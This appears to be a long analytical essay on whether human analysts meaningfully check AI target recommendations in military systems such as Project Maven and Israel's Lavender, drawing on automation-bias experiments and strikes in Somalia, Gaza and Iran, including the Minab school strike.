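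Users who had no part in training a model can still refuse to use it. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first models useless, so they disconnected them. The models later helped at times, although more than half of their detections were still wrong. The operators had more control than the labellers over whether to rely on Maven, because they could see how it performed in Somalia and switch it off.

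### What would settle the question

Outsiders have little data to judge how much control the NGA's analysts have. Kraus notes that Project Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests, and that its budget is classified.

One is error rates by condition. The NGA would have to report recall and precision separately for each type of object, terrain, weather and sensor, using images from places that weren't in the training data, and give analysts the same images for comparison. The rates wouldn't need to be equally good everywhere. If engineers had predicted that recall would fall from 85 percent in the desert to 40 percent in snow, and it did, they would have understood the model well enough to tell people when not to use it. A fall they hadn't predicted would count against the inference.

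The other is a log of corrections. For each detection that an analyst rejected or added, it would show when the correction entered the training data, when a new version reached users, and whether the same mistake came back. Suppose an analyst rejects a crane on 1 March and the corrected version reaches users on 20 May. If a satellite photographs the crane every day, analysts might have to reject it about 80 more times before then. Whitworth could fairly say that his analysts refine the models if most corrections took a few days and lasted. If many took months or never reached users, the analysts would mainly be correcting the models' output.

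Some of this would be useful to an enemy, who could wait for the weather in which Maven does worst. The NGA could reasonably publish rounded figures and give the details only to Congress and its auditors. It has much less reason to keep the details from the analysts and commanders who use the models, since they already have security clearances and may have to decide quickly whether an object in the snow is a launcher.

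## Do people check what the machine proposes?

An analyst may know that a model does badly in snow and still fail to notice that a particular detection is wrong. Experiments can measure how often this happens, because researchers know the right answers and can give wrong advice on purpose. One of the few experiments with future officers took place at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025.

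### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public's answers came from a 2022 survey. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

All participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The two kinds differed in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with no time limit, they identified ten more, with ten or seven seconds for each. These ten pictures hid parts of the aircraft, and the last five were harder than the first five.

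After most answers, the participant got a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The message described the teammate as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, the participant got no advice and the first answer stood.

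The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer in the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

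The estimated rates are about twice as high as the simple percentages because they count only trials with wrong advice. The simple percentages also include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. If half of the 516 cadet trials had wrong advice, the 20 mistakes would be 7.8 percent of those 258 trials. For the public, also assuming half, 143 mistakes in 796 trials would be 18 percent. The statistical model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, but this changes the rates very little. The margins of error are fairly wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

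Even these rates understate how often people followed wrong advice over their own judgment, because such advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer, and the public scored barely better than chance in the practice rounds. If both groups began the real trials with the same share of right answers as in the practice rounds, the cadets gave up about 10 percent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35 percent. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds were easier.

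The figures for correct advice are harder to accept. They seem to show that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice, but most of the 229 supposed rejections may be cadets who agreed with the AI and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues say the test covered advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But the total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so it probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with them. About 258 of the 516 would have had correct advice, and cadets who did as well as in practice would already have had the right answer in about 199 of those. The researchers also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

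### Why the cadets did better

The cadets seem to have paid more attention than the public to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. West Point wants its cadets to rely on a system as much as its testing justifies, and the cadets' behavior was consistent with doing so.

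Lessons about AI may not be the reason. Cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI, but in the statistical model, a participant's background in AI didn't predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Neither did trust in AI or practice scores. With these factors in the model, cadets still had about 60 percent lower odds of following wrong advice. This could be due to military training, the kind of student West Point admits, or how seriously cadets took a task that resembled their future work.

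The time between the surveys is another possible cause. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had seen chatbots give confident wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person still knows so little about AI that a new survey would give much the same result. But they also accept that the cadets' greater exposure to AI is partly due to those three years, which weakens their argument.

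The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the result, because nobody trained one group of cadets and compared it with an untrained group. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, was more careful, telling Defense One that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Most of Maven's 100,000 users probably have training closer to that average than to the cadets'.

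The participants were also volunteers. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 45 percent completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. The cadets who ignored the invitation may have been less careful.

The order of events probably matters more. Participants in the experiment had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. A Maven user normally sees the model's box at the same time as the object, and so has no earlier answer to defend. People may defer to the model more often when they have not first answered for themselves.

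On the other hand, the results suggest that even a quick check can be useful. The cadets had at most ten seconds to look at each aircraft, and they still resisted most of the wrong advice. They could do this because the right answer was visible and they knew which three features to check. Analysts rarely have both advantages when they look at a vehicle under netting, and they have neither when they review a score based on somebody's phone records.

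### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 members of the public, 1,000 adults in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Horowitz and Kahn proposed that people who know nothing about AI avoid its advice, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single score from 0 to 1. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to 25 percent in between, and fell to 16 percent at the highest.

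The study is often a useful reminder that a short introduction to AI could make people less careful. But its main measure was whether people changed their answers, and changing was right half the time. A rise from 20 to 25 percent shows that people relied on AI more, but not that they relied on it too much.

The curve is also uncertain at the top. In the published model, a person with index x differs from someone at zero by

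1.289x − 1.547x²

in the log-odds of changing an answer. This is highest at x = 0.42. It gives 16 percent only at x = 1, and nobody in the survey scored above 0.86, where the same formula gives a little under 20 percent. The fall to 16 percent therefore seems to be an extrapolation. Few people knew much about AI in any case: only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The West Point cadets don't fit this version of the curve well. Their average index was 0.41, or about 0.39 with the weights from the earlier study, which puts them close to the peak. They should have been among the most willing to change their answers, but they changed them less than the public did. The raw averages in the earlier study peak lower, at around 0.2, and fit the cadets better. Neither version is a sound basis for deciding how much AI training an analyst needs.

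Skill at the task offers a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, since people who are good at a task have more reason to trust their own answer. Participants who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. For an agency, this would mean that teaching people to recognise launchers protects them against a model's mistakes at least as much as teaching them about models does.

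### When the model is usually right

An analyst who works with the same model for months learns how often it fails. The experiments couldn't reproduce this, because participants saw only ten pictures and were told whether they were right only in the practice rounds. Their adviser was also wrong about half the time, and no agency would knowingly release such a model.

Better models may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review of automation bias by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The comparison does not show whether high accuracy made people careless or varying accuracy kept them alert. Either would be a problem for an agency that has worked hard to make its model reliable.

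An agency may still be better off with a more accurate model, even if analysts check it less carefully. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 detections wrong and an alert analyst catches 70 of the errors, so 30 reach the commander. A better model gets only 20 wrong, but the analyst, who has rarely seen it fail, catches just 4, so 16 reach the commander. The better model is safer, but the analyst now removes 4 errors instead of 70, so the model determines much more of what the commander believes. Improving the results can therefore conflict with keeping people in control of them.

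All of these errors concern something the machine proposed. People can also fail to act because the machine proposed nothing, and the West Point experiment could not test for this. In the earlier launcher example, the higher threshold left 30 of 100 launchers without an alert, and checking the alerts more carefully would not have found them.

There is some evidence that users notice when a model's overall performance declines. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told CSET that they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it. The developers were working in 90-day cycles, so the soldiers had someone to report the problem to. A general decline is also easier to notice than a single wrong box.

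### What analysts say about trust

Much of the research on working analysts concerns trust. *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, examined what intelligence analysts need in order to trust machine learning. Such research helps designers because analysts can explain which information they look for and where a new tool would get in the way. It can't measure how many wrong detections the same analysts would accept on a busy shift.

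The West Point results suggest that stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. The groups differed more on a more specific question, whether AI was on balance more accurate than people. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

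Analysts often ask for explanations of a model's output, but an explanation can mislead them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made people question the output and verify it independently.

Suppose a model labels a crane as a launcher, citing four axles and a long raised tube. The analyst looks for both features, finds them, and confirms the label. The explanation was accurate about what the model had found, but it directed the analyst to features that cranes and launchers share. It would be better to show the analyst some images without the model's label, ask what the object is, and then reveal the model's answer. This takes longer, so an agency would probably do it only for proposed targets and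 a sample of everything else.

### When a pair beats the better of the two

Checking is worthwhile only if the person and the model together do better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did worse than whichever was better alone, by a statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations.

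The average hides differences between tasks. MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the research took place, reported that pairs were most likely to succeed at tasks where people outperformed the AI. It also reported that pairs often fell short at making decisions but showed more promise in creative work. Confirming a detection is a decision, whereas drafting a report is partly creative, so human-machine teaming could work better for drafting a report than for confirming the detections it relies on.

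An example shows why it matters whether the person or the model is more accurate. Suppose both classify each of 100 vehicles as a launcher or not, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the person switches to the model's answer half the time if the model is right and a tenth of the time if it is wrong.

| Out of 100 vehicles | Model is better | Person is better |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone is right | 80 | 90 |
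| Model alone is right | 90 | 80 |
| Only the person is right | 8 | 18 |
| Only the model is right | 18 | 8 |
| The pair is right | 88.2 | 92.2 |

The person judges the model's advice equally well in both columns. When the model is better than the person, the pair gets fewer answers right than the model alone, because the person keeps too many wrong answers. With the same habits, a person who is better than the model gets more answers right with its advice than alone.

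In the 2024 comparison of Maven with analysts, the analysts were clearly more accurate. If they still are, having a person check the model's output should help on average. But if the NGA is right that its models have caught up, the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that requiring an analyst's approval could make the results less accurate. Officials who praise both the model's superior accuracy and the analyst's check should therefore be able to say which errors the analyst still catches.

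This would not be enough reason to drop the check. An agency often can't tell until afterwards whether the model or the analyst is better in a new place. The analyst may also have information that the model lacks, such as an intercepted message about the site. The experiments covered many kinds of work, most of it with much less at stake than an attack.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered a period that ended before most of today's language models existed. Defense One described the West Point experiment as a test of whether people trust "a mistaken chatbot", but the adviser in the experiment only told participants whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. Unlike a chatbot, it didn't argue for its answer or respond to questions.

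Medicine is a closer comparison. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues asked 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only the usual reference works scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it had access to better answers than their own but gained little from them. Intelligence analysts would face the added difficulty that nobody may find out for years whether a report on a foreign army was right, whereas the doctors' test cases had known diagnoses.

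### How much time there is for each target

People need time to check a machine's proposals at work, however well they can do it in an experiment. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to verify them was eroding. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

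Staffing figures are often cited alongside the speed. CSET reported in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's targeting cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier one had more than 2,000 staff. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold reduction in the time needed for targeting, but CSET was comparing numbers of people.

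The comparison has other limits. The corps achieved its result in exercises, where units fired at practice targets. The figure of 20 also leaves out the people who labelled the images and wrote the software, and at least 21 companies took part in the development.

A smaller cell does not necessarily judge targets less carefully. If the output really was the same, the new cell had 1 percent of the old one's working time for each target. If the old cell spent 20 hours of staff time on a target, the new one would spend 12 minutes. CSET describes the older process as manual and inefficient, from collecting the data to matching weapons, so much of the time saved could have come from work that involved no judgement. But if judging targets took up more than 1 percent of the old cell's time, the new cell must spend less time on judgement.

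If 20 people each worked 12 hours a day and did nothing except review targets, they would have 14,400 minutes between them, or just under three minutes for each of 5,000 daily targets.

| Targets a day | Where the number comes from | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Capacity with language models | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 1,000 | Capacity before language models | 14 minutes 24 seconds |
| 344 | Average number struck in Iran over 32 days | 42 minutes |

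This is only an illustration. No source describes 20 people reviewing 5,000 targets, and the US command for the Middle East surely had more people available. To have someone spend an hour on each target, the command would need about 417 people, each working one 12-hour day.

Capacity also differs from the number of targets that people approve. The last row uses a figure from Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), which cites the Trump administration's claim that 11,000 targets had been struck by the war's 32nd day. The daily average is about 7 percent of the daily capacity. Reviewers may have rejected many proposals, or the software may never have run at full capacity. The pace was also uneven, and CSIS reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it calls ten times what was possible before. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of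 AI Warfare*, Manson pointed out that AI need not be the reason for that day's pace. Planners can also prepare a list of targets long before a war begins, so we can't infer much from the first day's strikes about how long anyone had to check the targets.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a bolder claim in March 2026. He said that planning for the 2003 war had covered about a thousand targets and taken 50 to 100 people six months, while in Iran one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got about five minutes. These figures imply that planning a target took 1,300 to 2,600 times less work than before, whereas Sankar spoke of making American forces 50 times more productive than the adversary. He was promoting his company's product, and he probably did not mean that one person had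 reviewed all the evidence on 2,000 targets.

These averages are little guide to how a particular person checks proposals. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" may have done so because earlier proposals had been good, but a run of good proposals is weaker evidence than it seems. If he had checked 50 in a row and found them all correct, he could be 95 percent confident only that the error rate was below about 6 percent. At 5,000 targets a day, a 6 percent error rate would mean 300 wrong targets a day.

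### Planted errors and review logs

An agency could plant errors in its analysts' work to find out whether they check the model's output. Airports already do something similar, with software that adds fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards. An agency's software could label an image of an ordinary truck "launcher" and place it in the analyst's queue. Once the analyst had responded, the software would reveal the test and delete the false detection before it could reach a commander.

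If analysts caught 150 of 200 planted errors, the agency would know that they catch about 75 percent of such errors, give or take 6 points. It could compare the start of a shift with the end, or busy days with quiet ones, and find out whether analysts become less watchful after a better model arrives.

Planted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones, because anybody can reject an obvious error such as a launcher in the middle of a lake. Analysts would also look harder if they expected planted errors. That is a good reason to continue the tests permanently, but it means the results wouldn't apply to units without them.

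Testing whether people catch what the model misses is harder. Software could remove the model's box from around a real launcher in an image and record whether the analyst still finds the launcher, but in a live operation this might delay a warning. The agency could instead use archived images and mix them with new ones of the same place.

The software could easily log how often analysts reject a model's detections, but that rate is useful only when compared with how often the model is wrong. Suppose a careful second review of a random sample shows that 10 percent of the detections are wrong, while analysts reject only 2 percent. Then at least 8 percent of all detections are wrong but accepted. If analysts rejected 10 percent, they might be catching every error or rejecting only correct detections, and the agency would need the second review to tell which. The review would also show how many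 correct detections analysts reject, which the agency must know to tell whether their checking reduces errors at all.

The log should include the instructions in force at the time. Kahn and colleagues note that a military could tell people, in its own procedures, to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. If a unit orders its analysts to accept every detection with a score above 0.9, a low rejection rate reflects that order rather than the analysts' automation bias.

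Review times need similar care, because an average can hide large differences between targets. The 20 people with 5,000 targets might spend ten seconds on each of 4,500 and 27 minutes on each of the other 500, and the average would still be just under three minutes. This could be an excellent use of their time if the 4,500 were obvious and the 500 were doubtful, but they might also have approved the 4,500 without really looking. Planting errors among the targets that get ten-second reviews would show whether the reviewers were checking them.

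## What military operations have shown

The evidence from real operations comes from casualty records, anonymous testimony and leaks from official inquiries. No military seems to have published results from planting errors in its analysts' work during a war. In the best-known cases, software marked objects in drone video in Somalia, proposed buildings and people as targets in Gaza, and helped to draw up and rank long target lists in Iran.

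### Somalia after December 2017

In December 2017, Maven's first models reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia that housed US special forces. The models marked people and vehicles in drone video. The marks had no effect unless someone acted on them, and an officer still had to approve any strike.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared the two years before the models arrived with the two years after. The article is the version of his Airwars investigation published by The Intercept, an American news site. He used Airwars' records, which the group compiles largely from local reports. The counts below come from a summary of the Intercept article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

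| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. It is less certain that strikes became more likely to harm civilians. The share that did so rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but if the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

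A rise in strikes or deaths after the models arrived also doesn't show that the models caused it, because much else changed in the same campaign. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes or deaths without AI.

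Somalia's later history suggests that the rules for approving strikes matter a great deal. US forces carried out 124 strikes there in 2025, nearly double the previous annual record of 63, set in 2019. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026), a spokeswoman for US Africa Command confirmed that the increase corresponded to a directive giving commanders more authority to approve strikes. The arrival of Maven in 2017 can't explain this second jump, though newer versions of the software may have contributed.

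It isn't clear how much anyone used the models in the first two years. Special operators there disconnected the earliest versions, so some of the 153 strikes may have involved no AI.

Shabibi's claims are more careful than his headline. He writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and that an increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. According to Bot Mutiny, he accepts that other factors contributed. He also calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases, since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. This is a fair reading of the data, but the advocates' claim is also hard to test for the same reason, because deaths might have risen even more without the models.

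The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures for Somalia. The first models arrived there before Palantir replaced Google.

The US military has long disputed the number of civilian deaths in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, counting only incidents with fair local reporting or official confirmation. US forces have confirmed five. An internal document obtained by The Intercept (2019) shows that Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in 2018 and judged two of them credible. It also suggests that the command may have counted every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant, which would hide many mistakes. The command later re-examined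 several of its decisions because of Airwars' findings (The Intercept, 2020).

Airwars' figures can be wrong as well. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls them an important source but warns that researchers can easily attribute another country's strike to the United States because several countries operate in Somalia.

In April 2018 an American strike killed a woman, a child and four men. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported that a secret military investigation blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a strike cell whose members considered themselves inexperienced. The investigator still found that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement. The strike happened four months after Maven arrived, so it counts towards the higher total, but a rushed and inexperienced team could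 have made the same mistake without an AI model.

### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used at least two AI systems to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that armed groups may be using and recommends them for bombing. Lavender is a database that links individual men to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Neither system can carry out an attack, and an intelligence officer has to accept a recommendation before it goes further.

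The military has officially disclosed more about the Gospel. It said in a November 2023 blog post that the system gives a recommendation to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it to forces in the field. By then the military's targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza, but it's unclear how many came from the Gospel.

The Gospel had a known weakness before the war. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, studied the fighting of May 2021 and found that the system had data on targets but not on sites that analysts had examined and rejected. The military had discarded that intelligence. A launcher detector trained without any labelled cranes would have the same problem. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected it.

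The most serious allegations concern Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described it to the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which shared the testimony with the Guardian before publication. The +972 and Guardian reports, both published in April 2024, therefore rest on the same six people. The officers said that Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 men, and that the military approved its wide use after finding that a sample of the names was 90 percent accurate.

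One officer spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and reported having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972, the check often only confirmed that the target was a man, which is possible in 20 seconds but doesn't show whether he is a civilian.

If the sample was typical of the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check every name in 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 100 people a month of 12-hour days. The war had lasted six months by the time the testimony appeared, so a large military could probably have properly reviewed who was on the list, even if it had to act quickly once it located someone. The shortage of time therefore seems to have come mostly from the military's own demands.

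Many civilians could have died even if every name had been right. The officers said commanders had authorised in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. For a junior militant the limit was 15 in the first week of the war, and at other times it was as low as five or as high as 20. For the most senior commanders it was over 100. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked suspected militants until they went home, where, according to one official, the military bombed them "as a first option". People, not Lavender, set the limits and chose the family home as the place to attack.

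The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It says it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It says the "system" in question is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected harm to civilians for each target and doesn't strike when that harm would be excessive.

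Later reporting shifted attention from the analyst with 20 seconds to the senior officers who decided how much evidence was enough. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that Lavender assigned people a percentage score, and that at the start of the war the military had reduced the human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a prediction from two pieces to one.

The testimony and the later reporting both describe software that rated people, a person who approved each target, and a military that lowered its standards after the attacks of 7 October 2023 because it wanted more targets. They differ mainly in whether they emphasise the short reviews or the level of certainty the military accepted. More reviewers would help if the short reviews were the main problem, but if the low standard was, they might only have applied it more carefully.

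A commander who approves a list knowing that one name in ten is wrong has made a real decision. One of the officers defended it by saying that with junior militants "you're willing to take the margin of error". But that decision covered thousands of people at once, and according to the officers, hardly anyone then decided whether a particular man belonged on the list.

In its denial, the military accepts that the database exists, that it holds information on individual operatives, and that analysts use it when they look for targets. The two sides disagree about whether the analysts examined each person independently, and neither has published anything that would let an outsider check.

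### Iran and the school in Minab

US Central Command used the Maven Smart System in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials credited the system with helping to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

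The role of the language model is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is very close to the number of targets struck, so the account may attribute the whole system's output to Claude. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is only one part of a larger platform. No one seems to have shown publicly that Claude proposed a specific target that turned out to be wrong.

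Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab on that first day. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. Other counts reach about 175.

The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main American target database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the target database. Others reviewed the building in later years, but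 nobody updated the database.

### Old data, human choices and the model

The outdated record is the best-supported cause. The Decoder describes a 1980s database, MIDB, that relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule, although the Government Accountability Office pointed out serious deficiencies in 2020. Planners reportedly also used a seven-year-old satellite image that didn't show the school. This is odd, because even older commercial images, from 2018, did show the playground. The military's image may have been older than reported or less clear, or the people who looked at it may not have recognised what they saw.

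Several human choices made the mistake more likely. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the teams responsible for protecting civilians. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting, which a former senior intelligence official considered unthinkable to skip on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

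Relying too much on software was one of these human choices. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, these staff took the lack of a warning as evidence that the record was sound, although the software was never responsible for checking it. That would be automation bias, even though the software gave no wrong advice.

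An error by the model itself is the least supported explanation. Maven could have matched the coordinates to the wrong record, or Claude could have invented a reason to strike, but no such error has come to light. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported early on that its sources blamed people, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting doesn't establish that AI decided to attack the school. The later finding that people relied too much on AI doesn't contradict Semafor's sources, because over-reliance is a human error.

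AI may still have contributed to the strike. A wrong record does harm only when somebody uses it, and software that quickly turns thousands of records into strike plans will use more of the wrong ones. The same kind of software could also have prevented the strike. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps will reduce errors.

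A check by people might not have taken long either. If someone needs five minutes to find a recent image of a fixed site and compare it with the database, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or one shift for ten or eleven people. The school had been separate from the base for almost nine years, so reviewers could have done this well before the order to attack. But earlier reviewers were presumably less rushed, and the database stayed wrong. More time would probably have helped only if the reviewers had looked at new images and someone had been responsible for correcting the record.

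The official findings remain mostly secret. The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and by July investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. Lawmakers demanded the results that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months and that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November elections. The Pentagon, however, maintained that the investigation was still going on.

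A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where tungsten pellets hit a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. That finding applies to the United States whether people or software put the sites on the target list.

### Could the person who approved have refused?

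In all three cases, a person approved the strikes, as officials maintain. It is harder to find out whether that person had enough time and information to reject them.

| | Time to refuse | Information to refuse | Did such a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, strikes after Maven arrived | Unknown for most strikes; too short in the one inquiry described | Drone video and other intelligence, of unknown quality | The public record can't answer |
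| Gaza, junior militants on Lavender's list | About 20 seconds, on one officer's account; the military says analysts examine each target independently | Often little beyond the listing itself, on the officers' account | Probably not in many cases, if the testimony is accurate |
| Iran, the school in Minab | Short before the assault, but years in which to correct the record | The government had it, but the target database didn't | Probably not |

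Somalia is the hardest case to judge. A person who watches a vehicle on live video for an hour may know far more about it than the model does, and can easily ignore a box the model has drawn wrongly, but may still know almost nothing about who is inside. That was the real uncertainty when Maven detected the vehicle near al-Baghdadi's compound in 2019.

In Gaza, the senior officers who approved Lavender's use had time to think and knew its estimated error rate. The officer who had 20 seconds to review each name lacked that time and apparently had nothing to check the name against. Most of the judgement therefore took place before that officer saw any name.

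In Minab, the person who noticed the changes had recorded them. A commander who saw that note could easily have refused the strike, since nobody has suggested that the military meant to hit a school. The failure was that the note did not reach someone with the power to act on it, and requiring a person to approve every strike does not ensure that such notes reach that person.

### Tracing harm to a model

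Investigators can't determine what part a model played in a mistaken strike unless they know the military used one, which can be hard to establish. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. One strike on 2 February killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and the Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process".

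Both statements could be true if the models helped with other targets that day. But an outsider can't tell whether that happened, whether the people who made the statements meant different things by AI, or whether the investigators found no indication of AI use because the military keeps no record of it.

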